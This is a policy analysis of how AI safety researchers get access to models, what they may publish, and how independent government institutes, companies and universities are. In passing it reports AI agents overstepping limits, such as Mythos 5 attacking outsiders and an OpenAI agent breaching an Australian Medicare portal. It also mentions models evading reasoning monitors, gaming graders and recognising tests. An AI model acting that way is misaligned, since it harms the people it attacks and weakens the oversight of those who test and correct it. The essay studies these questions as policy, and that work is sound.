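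The damage in this case was modest. By November the institute had tested both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and both models did well. Starting a study of why models misbehave six weeks late does little harm to alignment research. But nobody in Britain could have known in September that the new models would do well, and if one had behaved like Mythos 5, the institute would have lost its chance to warn Anthropic before release.

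The American request was supposed to affect only the order of testing, but order matters a great deal when a release date is fixed. If a company plans to release a model 30 days after finishing it and the US government uses all 30, an ally gets no time to test it. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as their institutes did with two models in 2024. A written agreement would help Britain more than the quiet reversal in October, which the White House could undo without announcing it.

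The inspection power that British ministers are seeking would help against a company that refused access for its own reasons, but much less against another request from the American government. A company that had to choose between the two governments could stop selling the model in Britain, and losing British customers would hurt it far less than losing the American government's goodwill. The EU is in a stronger position because its market is much larger, but even it had to wait for the American export ban to end.

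The institute's skill is probably a better source of bargaining power. An American government that wants safe models has some reason to keep examiners who find faults like those in Mythos 5. But a laboratory that depends on goodwill may hesitate to criticise the people who grant it.

The episode also gives supporters of a European frontier laboratory a new argument. EFAI's member states would not need the US government's permission to examine a model they had trained themselves. They could study its training records, retrain it and examine its internals. But they would learn little from this about how Claude or GPT behaves, and Europeans will probably keep using American models. A government that only wants a model whose internals it can study can also download an open-weight one for free.

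### Whether open-weight models are enough for universities

Universities have much less bargaining power than a government institute, so they depend heavily on open-weight models. The best of these trail closed models by roughly four to eight months, according to measurements by the UK institute and the US centre.

Open-weight models from earlier in the year are advanced enough for many questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a probe can detect lying, or whether retraining removes a hidden goal, needs a model that can lie well or pursue a goal competently, and these models can do both. Researchers can also repeat each other's experiments exactly, because the weights stay the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time.

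Running a large model is affordable, too. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A group would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it, and perhaps 16 to run it comfortably. At $3 an hour per chip, 16 chips would cost about $1,150 a day. A £200,000 grant would pay for months of experiments like these, though retraining the whole model would take several times as much memory.

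The gap matters more for misbehaviour that first appears in the most advanced models. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in July 2026. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind, universities would get one of similar ability between November 2026 and March 2027. That model might not behave the same way, because another developer's training tasks will have different faults. An academic might wait eight months, find that the open-weight model behaves well, and still not know why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders.

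Researchers also can't use open-weight models to study how a company's complete product behaves, with its filters, instructions and monitoring. Universities have no control over the supply of these models. The strongest ones come from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing weights.

Some schemes give academics more than public access, but most only make the public interface cheaper to use. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety researchers. If a long agent run costs $5, then $1,000 buys 200 runs, which is enough to reveal a fault that appears in 10% of runs. Catching a fault that appears in one run in 4,000 would take 12,000 runs and cost $60,000.

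The US National Science Foundation has instead paid for access to large open-weight models. In 2024 it gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University in Boston. Researchers send the service an experiment, and it runs the experiment on one of these models and returns the activations they asked for. A small group can therefore study the inside of a model that it couldn't afford to run, but the service doesn't provide access to closed models. The UK institute's Alignment Project likewise offers academics money and computing power more than access to companies' models.

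Academics may have a better chance of seeing inside a closed model by working for a government than by asking the developer. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, to evaluate models, and they could in principle examine source code that no university could obtain on request. In the United States, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would involve university-run centres with security clearances. Both routes would help a few specialists answer a government's questions, but would not let a doctoral student test their own idea on an unreleased model. Anyone given access would probably also have to accept limits on what they could publish.

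A public laboratory could do more for outside researchers by acting as a go-between. An academic might develop a lie-detecting probe on an open-weight model and send it to the UK institute, which would ask a company to run it on a closed one. The academic would get back a score and some checked examples, and the weights would never leave the company. This would take some of the company's staff time and reveal little to its rivals. The arrangement would still need the company's consent and, for American companies, probably the White House's too.

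## Freedom to publish

Outsiders who test an unreleased model usually have to accept limits on what they can publish about it. These limits are only one reason alignment research stays unpublished, and the reasons differ between companies, government bodies and universities.

### Why research stays unpublished

Commercial secrecy protects information that a rival could use. A company that explains exactly how it trained a more honest model also gives away part of how it trains models in general. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had become more reluctant to publish work that showed its Gemini models in a bad light.

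Confidentiality agreements extend a company's secrecy to outsiders. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval. A narrow agreement might cover only technical details that the company shared, but a right to approve the whole text could also affect the conclusions.

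Security classification is a legal restriction, and people who violate it can go to prison. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons design is secret as soon as somebody produces it. This is why the National Nuclear Security Administration could give Anthropic only a list of warning signs for its classifier. Staff at the national laboratories must also submit unclassified papers for review before release.

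Some details are dangerous no matter who discovers them, such as a working attack on widely used software or a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. Researchers can often publish the finding and leave out those details.

Political embarrassment is harder to document because officials rarely give it as a reason. A minister might not want the public to know that a model the government has just bought ignores instructions. Companies have a similar reason to avoid bad publicity.

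| Reason | Companies | Public AI institutes | National laboratories | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Very common | When they hold company information | In joint projects with companies | Mainly in research that companies sponsor |
| Confidentiality agreements | Staff and contractors sign them | Common in tests before release | Common in joint projects | Only with special access |
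| Security classification | On some government contracts | Some work with security agencies | Common | Rare |
| Hazardous detail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embarrassment | Bad publicity | Ministers' concerns | Ministers' and sponsors' concerns | Weakest, though funders may object |

Someone who wants to hide an embarrassing result can cite one of the other reasons, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference. The American government's treatment of its own testing centre is a good example.

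### The American halt

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The directive came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models and sharing its work inside government.

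The White House has said little about the decision. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and instead sent a statement about the president's new task force and American leadership in AI.

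NIST's news list for the centre includes several items from after the reported order, so the Associated Press's statement that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The centre finished testing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It then published guidance on handling incidents and, after the Associated Press story, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until 22 February.

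| Subject | Published before the June order | Published after it |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Two joint assessments with the UK institute, under the centre's original name | None on the centre's news list |
| Chinese models | DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (with the UK institute), GLM-5.3 |
| Methods and guidance | Cheating on tests, statistics for evaluations, monitoring after release | Incident response, measuring uplift |

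Even before June, the centre published little about individual American models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but its news list on NIST's site, as of early June, contains no separate assessment of an American model after the two joint ones. Some of those evaluations may have been parts of the same study, and the work on cheating did include American models. Still, the order seems mainly to have formalised an existing lack of reports on individual American models.

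Fear of misuse doesn't explain this pattern well. The GLM-5.2 report stated that the model would help build cyberattacks and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a criminal could use that information immediately. A similar report on a closed American model would help criminals less, because the company could add a filter or close their accounts. An official could reply that weaknesses in the American models matter more because those models are more capable.

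Confidentiality agreements explain more, because the centre needs a company's consent to test an unreleased American model but can download a Chinese one and publish what it likes. Politics may also have played a part. When the centre reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, the announcement on NIST's site quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, also found a Chinese model behind the leading American ones, according to the AI Security Institute. These findings are legitimate, but a government that publishes comparisons with foreign models while holding back reports on domestic ones gives the public an incomplete account of the risks.

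Some of the criticism came from the president's own party. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. The same argument applies to American models, which far more American businesses use than use DeepSeek's.

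The centre may also have found problems that the public never hears about. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. The centre may have found fewer or reported them privately. Transformer adds that in May the Commerce Department removed, without giving a reason, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

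### The testing framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework required by the June order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this met the order's deadline. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported the next day that the White House had not released the framework document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it.

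Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is good reason to keep the test tasks secret, because a company that knew them could train a model to pass them, or to fail them if failing meant an earlier release. But publishing the rules around the tests would reveal little about the tasks. The government could say which kinds of skill it measures, how it sets the threshold and how a developer can challenge a mistake.

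Budd notes that under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without seeing the evidence. This discretion could also hold back alignment research. If the agency's testers saw a model attack a computer it had been told not to attack, people who study such behaviour would need the transcript, but it could stay secret because it also showed how the attack worked.

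In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that few people would object to any one of the order's security measures, but argues that outsiders can't check how the government carries them out. The Federation of American Scientists argues more broadly that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith".

### What the UK institute publishes and withholds

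The UK institute publishes far more than the US centre, but it has never promised to publish everything. When it set out its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It also said it would publish a selection of results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. Its 2025 research agenda has a similar caveat.

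The public also had to wait for an overall picture. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared about two years after testing began, although individual studies had come out in the meantime.

The AI Security Institute has an agreement with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications, including work on monitoring models' written reasoning. Joint authorship gives the company's researchers a say in what a paper contains. This is normal between scientists, but it makes the paper a less independent check on the company. For the institute's own studies, it matters whether a company can block a draft or only comment on it. Companies have good reason to see a draft early, since they can correct mistakes in it and fix dangerous faults before publication.

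The institute's record suggests that companies have little control over its conclusions. In September it published unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI was describing the model as better aligned. It has also disclosed its own mistakes. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute made a public statement on 4 August about its July testing incident, seven days after its staff noticed the problem. The incident was partly the institute's fault, so the statement is strong evidence that embarrassment alone doesn't stop it from publishing.

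*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is weaker evidence of this. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote it on 29 November, and the institute posted it the next day. The government put a copy on its own website, so Burnham's office presumably wanted the public to see it, or at least did not mind.

Burnham was already arguing for stronger action at the time. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that Burnham told MPs that week that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm. After receiving the letter, he committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027.

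The institute is part of the British government, which usually keeps officials' advice to ministers private. Its directors can probably publish technical studies on their own authority, but they would find it much harder to publish advice against a minister's wishes, especially a letter warning that the government's own plans were unsafe.

### What companies publish, and when

Companies publish a great deal. Their reports on new models can run to hundreds of pages, and much of what outsiders know about misbehaving agents comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic released a full transcript of a break-in by Mythos 5, which few government agencies would do after a similar failure. The companies are also free to publish favourable work quickly and take longer over the rest.

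In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until then, Australian officials could not check what the agent had seen, close the gap it had used or warn anyone affected, and other governments could not look for similar break-ins.

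A company may disclose an incident late because it did not notice it sooner, or because it noticed and kept quiet. Many of OpenAI's 19 published cases took months to come to light, partly because the company had not found them sooner. Better monitoring would fix the first problem, and a deadline for telling victims would fix the second. To judge a company fairly, outsiders need to know when the incident happened, when an employee first recognised it and when the company told the victim.

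Incident reports are also more urgent than ordinary research. A company can reasonably spend months checking a paper on a new training method, since a mistake could mislead everyone who uses the method. But if its AI agent hacks someone's computer, the company should tell the owner within days, even if it doesn't yet know why the agent misbehaved.

### Account bans and legal protection

University researchers usually decide for themselves when to publish, but company terms can restrict the research itself. To test a closed model, researchers need an account and must accept the company's terms. Many companies forbid users to bypass safeguards or try to produce harmful output, which a safety researcher may need to do. The terms may also forbid using a model's answers to build a competing model, which can worry a group that trains small models for experiments.

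In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had sent emails threatening to cut off users who tried to get its o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning. One recipient, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems, complained that this hindered legitimate safety testing. OpenAI had a commercial motive to protect the reasoning, since rivals could train on it, but safety researchers have good reason to want it too.

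Losing an account can end a project. If a company closes a doctoral student's account after 600 of 1,000 planned trials, the student may have to start again on another model. A student who expects this might avoid the riskiest questions, and nobody would know that the research was missing.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would make two promises:

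- a legal safe harbour, under which they would not sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find; and
- a technical safe harbour, under which they would not close those people's accounts for the same work.

If a company decides who counts as a good-faith researcher, it can favour its friends, so the proposal would let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for applicants and would allow appeals against suspensions. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. A company can easily make such a promise, but it can withdraw it later unless the law or a contract makes it binding.

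Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover research on whether a model lies, because lying is not obviously a security flaw. In 2024, the US government refused researchers' request for an exemption from the copyright rules against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the main obstacles were companies' terms and account controls, which an exemption would not remove.

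An academic who used a public laboratory as a go-between would avoid a ban but might have to follow the laboratory's confidentiality rules. A legal safe harbour is therefore better for researchers who want to publish everything, while a go-between is better for those who need more access than ordinary customers have.

### When secrecy is justified

People who favour secrecy can point to real dangers. Nobody should publish a working attack on hospital software before hospitals can install a fix. Alignment researchers have another reason for caution, because AI companies train models on text from the internet. If an institute publishes the scenarios it uses to test for sabotage, later models may be trained on them and recognise the test. Publishing a method for detecting deception could also help a model learn to evade detection.

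A delay or a partial release is usually enough. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An institute can publish how it designed a test, how many runs it did and how often the model misbehaved, while keeping the exact scenarios private for testing future models. It can also show the full test to a few outside experts, who can check it for mistakes.

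Secrecy can leave errors in research uncorrected, even when nobody means to hide them. University researchers corrected the UK institute's theorem on prover-estimator debate because the institute had published it. If the institute had kept the paper secret, its staff might have built a safety case on a false result.

The case for secrecy is also much weaker for most alignment research than for tests of dangerous capabilities. A proof about debate gives a criminal nothing to use, and the finding that graders reward cheating mainly helps developers write better graders. A body that does both kinds of work should therefore have separate rules for each. Otherwise an order meant to keep information about cyberattacks secret could also delay a study of why models ignore their instructions.

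### A record of withheld work

Publication counts can't show which institution is most open, because outsiders don't see how many studies went unpublished. If a company completes 200 studies and publishes 60, and an institute completes 40 and publishes 30, the company has published twice as many but a much smaller share (30% against 75%).

The share of assessments published can also mislead on its own. Suppose two institutes each finish 40 assessments of models from their own country, half of them favourable, and each publishes 18. The first releases nine favourable reports and nine unfavourable ones, while the second releases 15 favourable and three unfavourable. A reader of the second institute's reports would think that five in six of the models did well, when only half did.

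Medicine has dealt with a similar problem by asking researchers to register clinical trials before they know the results. Alignment laboratories could likewise record the question and the date in a register when they start a study. When the study ends, the laboratory would add whether it had published the results in full, in part or not at all, which of the five reasons applied, who made the decision and when someone would review it. For a classified study, the public entry might contain only the broad subject and the year.

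Someone independent would have to check the entries, because a laboratory could leave out an embarrassing study or give "security" as the reason for withholding it. In Britain, a few security-cleared members or advisers of a parliamentary committee could read a random sample of the withheld studies. If they read 30 out of 100 and agreed with the stated reason in 28 cases, the public could have some confidence in the reasons given for the other 70. Companies could give an outside auditor the same access under a confidentiality agreement. Universities could add studies they abandoned because a company closed an account.

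The register would need to distinguish exploratory work from completed studies, since researchers drop many ideas after an afternoon and recording each one would help nobody. A sensible threshold might be a month of one person's time, or any test of an unreleased model. The register should record incidents separately, with the dates of discovery and notification, because a company could publish all its planned research and still take three months to tell a government about a break-in.

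## Independence from regulators, ministers and companies

Regulatory entanglement means ties between researchers and the people who make, enforce or must obey the rules, when those ties may distort the research. Researchers whose laboratory depends on a company for models, or on a minister for money, can work out which findings would cause trouble, and may tone down a study or never begin it without being told to. Even a complete register of withheld studies would miss these cases.

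### Three legal settings

| Body | Parent | Power to punish companies | Access to closed models | Who can give it orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Cabinet Office | None | By consent | British ministers |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Fines and orders, through the Commission | By consent or on demand | The Commission's political leaders |
| US centre | NIST, a standards agency | None | By consent | The commerce secretary and, increasingly, the White House |

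One argument for keeping researchers separate from regulators is that companies tell independent researchers more. An engineer who suspects that a faulty grader taught a model to hide its mistakes might mention this to a visiting scientist, but probably not to one whose colleagues can fine the company. In the EU, the Commission can also fine a company for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, so lawyers will check every sentence of the answer and remove most hunches.

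Aviation provides good evidence for this. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had reached only that airline's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting such errors, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, has run the scheme for the FAA. It removes names from the reports before sharing the lessons.

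The evidence from AI is much less clear. By April 2026 the UK institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview, while most European agencies had barely discussed the model with Anthropic and the Commission couldn't get access. This fits the idea that companies avoid enforcers. But IAPP reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a similar model in May, less than three months before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

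The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* gives a different explanation: the EU had nobody who could deal with Anthropic on the same technical level. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay scales and months of bureaucracy made it hard to hire specialists. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK institute had over 100 technical staff and could pay more.

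Later events don't suggest that the Commission's powers silenced anyone. Anthropic published its long and self-critical account of the break-ins in September, when the Commission could already fine it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that the agency, ENISA, got GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release but waited five months for a Mythos model. Both developers faced the same law, so other factors, including the American export ban, must explain most of the difference.

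Voluntary openness also had limits. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about the summer's break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny (2026), *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, relaying a Euronews report). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from "a company blog post" (高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and a company that thinks it doesn't has a reason to answer narrowly.

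### Whether a laboratory without powers must be friendly

The opposite worry is that a laboratory with no legal powers has to stay on good terms with the companies, since it depends on their voluntary cooperation. Drug regulators don't have this problem, because a company must give the Food and Drug Administration its trial data before it can sell a new drug in the United States, even if relations between them are poor.

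The UK institute is in a weaker position. When the government renamed it in February 2025, ministers told Parliament that its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. Kelly reports that after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute's usual tests, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with partners including Anthropic.

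The institute's researchers have been blunter than its press officers. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls the institute one of the most direct critics of how frontier agents behave, and the institute published its harshest study of Mythos 5 two months after the missed tests. So there is little sign that dependence on companies has softened its main findings, though it could still affect smaller choices, such as which result goes in the summary.

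A publicly funded institute needs a company's permission to test a closed model before release, but it can download open-weight models. An outsider could check whether this dependence softens the institute's reports by seeing whether its summaries describe equally bad results more gently for closed models.

An Associated Press story carried by ABC News contrasts AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency buys the cars from dealers like any other customer, so carmakers can't block the tests. A laboratory can likewise test open-weight models and released products without the developer's permission, but not a model still in training.

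Strong powers don't guarantee a regulator's independence either, because it may still rely on companies for staff or money. The FAA had the power to ground Boeing's 737 MAX, but it had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and in return the regulator works to agreed deadlines.

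A standards agency needs companies' help to write standards that they will use. The US centre's mandate also includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may simply want test results that customers trust, but it probably doesn't expect a larger centre to harm its interests.

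### The White House and the US centre

In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of starting. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Also around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to help manage the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a 12 October report by The Information, describes this invitation and the administration's plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

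On 8 November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The AP cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there. This may be the same arrangement that The Information described or an addition to it.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or change or play down its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the October plan.

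The defenders have a point, since the centre was never independent of politicians. It answered to a cabinet secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had used its findings on DeepSeek to declare American dominance. A small body also can't do much good if the president's advisers ignore it.

Informal reporting is worse than formal reporting because an adviser can ask in a meeting for a paragraph to be removed without anyone outside knowing. An acting director with another full-time job will also find it harder to refuse. The arrangement also gives one person a good deal of control, because Cairncross was among the officials who paused the centre's public reports, and Cairncross's office asked companies to keep new models from the UK institute. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The centre could make interference easier to detect by keeping a written record of every White House request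 and giving it to Congress.

### The UK institute and its ministers

The UK institute also works at the centre of government. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the same announcement, the AI minister thanked her for building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones.

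An adviser who has done the research can explain it better than a generalist. But someone who both promotes AI investment and oversees tests of AI companies has to balance two aims. Leung's new roles should reduce the conflict a little because someone else will become the prime minister's adviser, although the vice-chair will still advise the government on the same subject.

The institute is preparing international standards for the G20, and this work will tie it more closely to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency. His office says he has asked AI companies to work with the institute on the standards and has offered them the institute's independent evaluations.

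The institute's experts will probably write better standards than diplomats would, but its researchers may later find flaws in those standards. Suppose a standard requires companies to monitor their agents' written reasoning, and a month before the summit the institute's red team finds that a new model can evade such monitors. Publishing the result would embarrass the prime minister and the colleagues who wrote the standard. A separate body could write the standards, or the red team could have a written right to publish without approval.

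So far the institute and the prime minister have mostly wanted the same things. For example, Burnham asked the institute to publish its November letter warning of growing risks, and the warning supported his campaign. A finding that contradicted government policy would be a much better test of the institute's independence.

The AI Office also has political superiors. The Next Web notes that the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act to help competitiveness, and that the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. A European scientist who finds a serious fault in an American model may therefore cause a trade dispute for the Commission.

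### Company money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services help fund the Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant. The UK government gave no separate figures for the other three companies in its announcement. Amazon's support includes computing power.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders should test ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, since today's main methods may stop working. The company says its grant doesn't influence the selection process and only lets more of the already vetted projects go ahead. That is plausible, because OpenAI joined after the applications had come in.

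The selection process has several safeguards. UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Research sponsors, who are experts assigned by the project team, review the first short applications. The team considers conflicts of interest from this stage on.
2. The sponsors help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals.
3. A panel that excludes those sponsors assesses the full proposals, so that nobody judges a proposal they helped to write.
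4. A selection board makes the decision.

However, about seven in eight applications had been eliminated before the independent panel saw any, so the sponsors' preferences may matter more than the panel's.

Funders also have more say than OpenAI's statement suggests. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. Funders can also direct their money to particular projects. Brooks, for example, describes the four Canadian grants as part of the Canadian institute's own programme at CIFAR. If a company had the same freedom, it could fund theory instead of a project that attacks the company's own monitoring system, though it couldn't necessarily rescue a proposal that the panel had rejected. There is no public evidence that any company has chosen projects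 this way.

Limits on publication depend partly on who funds the project. The institute told applicants that it would set the limits case by case, and that projects with venture capital might face extra restrictions on commercial information. The Alignment Project has nonetheless supported at least one published study with an awkward result, which showed how easily later training can undo alignment midtraining.

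Some of the fund's expert advisers also have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers will guide the fund's direction and research focus. They include Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, which received a grant from the fund. Advisers who help set priorities do not necessarily vote on individual grants, and it would be hard to find seven experts without such ties in a field this small. The institute could still publish who recused themselves from each decision, which funder paid for each project, and any case where a funder's score changed the result.

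### Staff who move between them

According to The Decoder, the UK institute built its reputation partly by hiring well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving had worked at both. Such researchers know where a company's records are and which questions its staff would rather avoid. They may also have former colleagues there, own shares in the company or hope to return.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its safety committee. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was a senior technical adviser at the US centre. The OpenAI Foundation said the government job was continuing, and that Christiano would take no part in the centre's OpenAI business or in any of its model evaluations. But Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to the government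 job in the past tense.

This strict rule is justified, because an OpenAI director who tested Anthropic's models would have an obvious conflict of interest. But it also prevents a centre with few alignment experts from using one of the best-known in the field for its main work. And because the rule covers future decisions, people still know whatever they have already learned about a rival's unreleased models.

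Long bans on changing jobs would prevent some conflicts of interest but do too much harm to recruitment. A researcher who expected to spend two years unemployed after leaving the institute might never join. A lighter rule would require staff to report any talks about a job at a frontier company and immediately stop testing that company's models. After leaving, they could be required to wait six months before handling the company's dealings with the institute.

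### Universities that take company money

A university doesn't answer to a minister day to day, but it may rely on companies for students' salaries, computing power and models. Zico Kolter, a professor who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, also leads a four-person panel at OpenAI that can stop the release of an unsafe model, according to Fortune (2025). An academic may well be a better choice for that job than an employee. But when a professor with such a role comments on OpenAI's safety, readers need to know about the role, just as they would for a government tester.

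Smaller sums can threaten independence more than larger ones if the recipient depends on them. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship gives outside researchers stipends, technical support and access to its models from September 2026 to February 2027, according to *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026). A tenured professor can carry on after losing a grant like this, but a junior researcher who relies on OpenAI for both income and model access has much more to lose by attacking the company's work during the fellowship.

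Drug research gives good reason to worry about company funding, because reviews have repeatedly found that trials paid for by manufacturers favour the manufacturer's product more often than other trials do. Researchers can produce this result without being dishonest, by choosing a weak rival treatment for comparison or measuring the outcome most likely to improve. An alignment researcher could similarly test a company's monitor against easy attacks.

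The same three questions apply to a professor and to the UK institute: whether the company can choose the topic, whether it can delay or change the paper, and whether the research could continue if the company suddenly withdrew. A department that gets 5% of its money from each of four companies could more easily continue its research if one company withdrew than a department that gets 20% from a single company. Universities should also disclose free access to models, since it can be worth more to a researcher than cash.

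### A law for the UK institute

Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that calls for regulation are growing and the institute is treading "a delicate path". ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the institute into a regulator that can enforce safety standards. The group says the government has already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan seemed reluctant to legislate in the autumn. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he argued copyright law already makes it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement. Copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without a licence, but that is not a ban on training. Ministers have since proposed the inspection powers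 in the cybersecurity bill.

"Statutory footing" can mean at least three things, and Parliament could grant any of them without the others.

A law could protect the institute from ministers. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, gets its money through the Treasury but has complete discretion over its forecasts by law. MPs on the Treasury Committee must agree to the appointment of its chair. The UK institute's director could have similar protection and a duty to publish unless one of a few listed reasons applied. ControlAI's plan offers less protection from ministers, because its regulator would still have been under the science ministry, which no longer exists.

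A law could instead give the institute the right to demand evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine airlines or write the rules. A similar right would have helped the institute test its suspicion about Mythos 5's training, at least if the company was within reach of British law.

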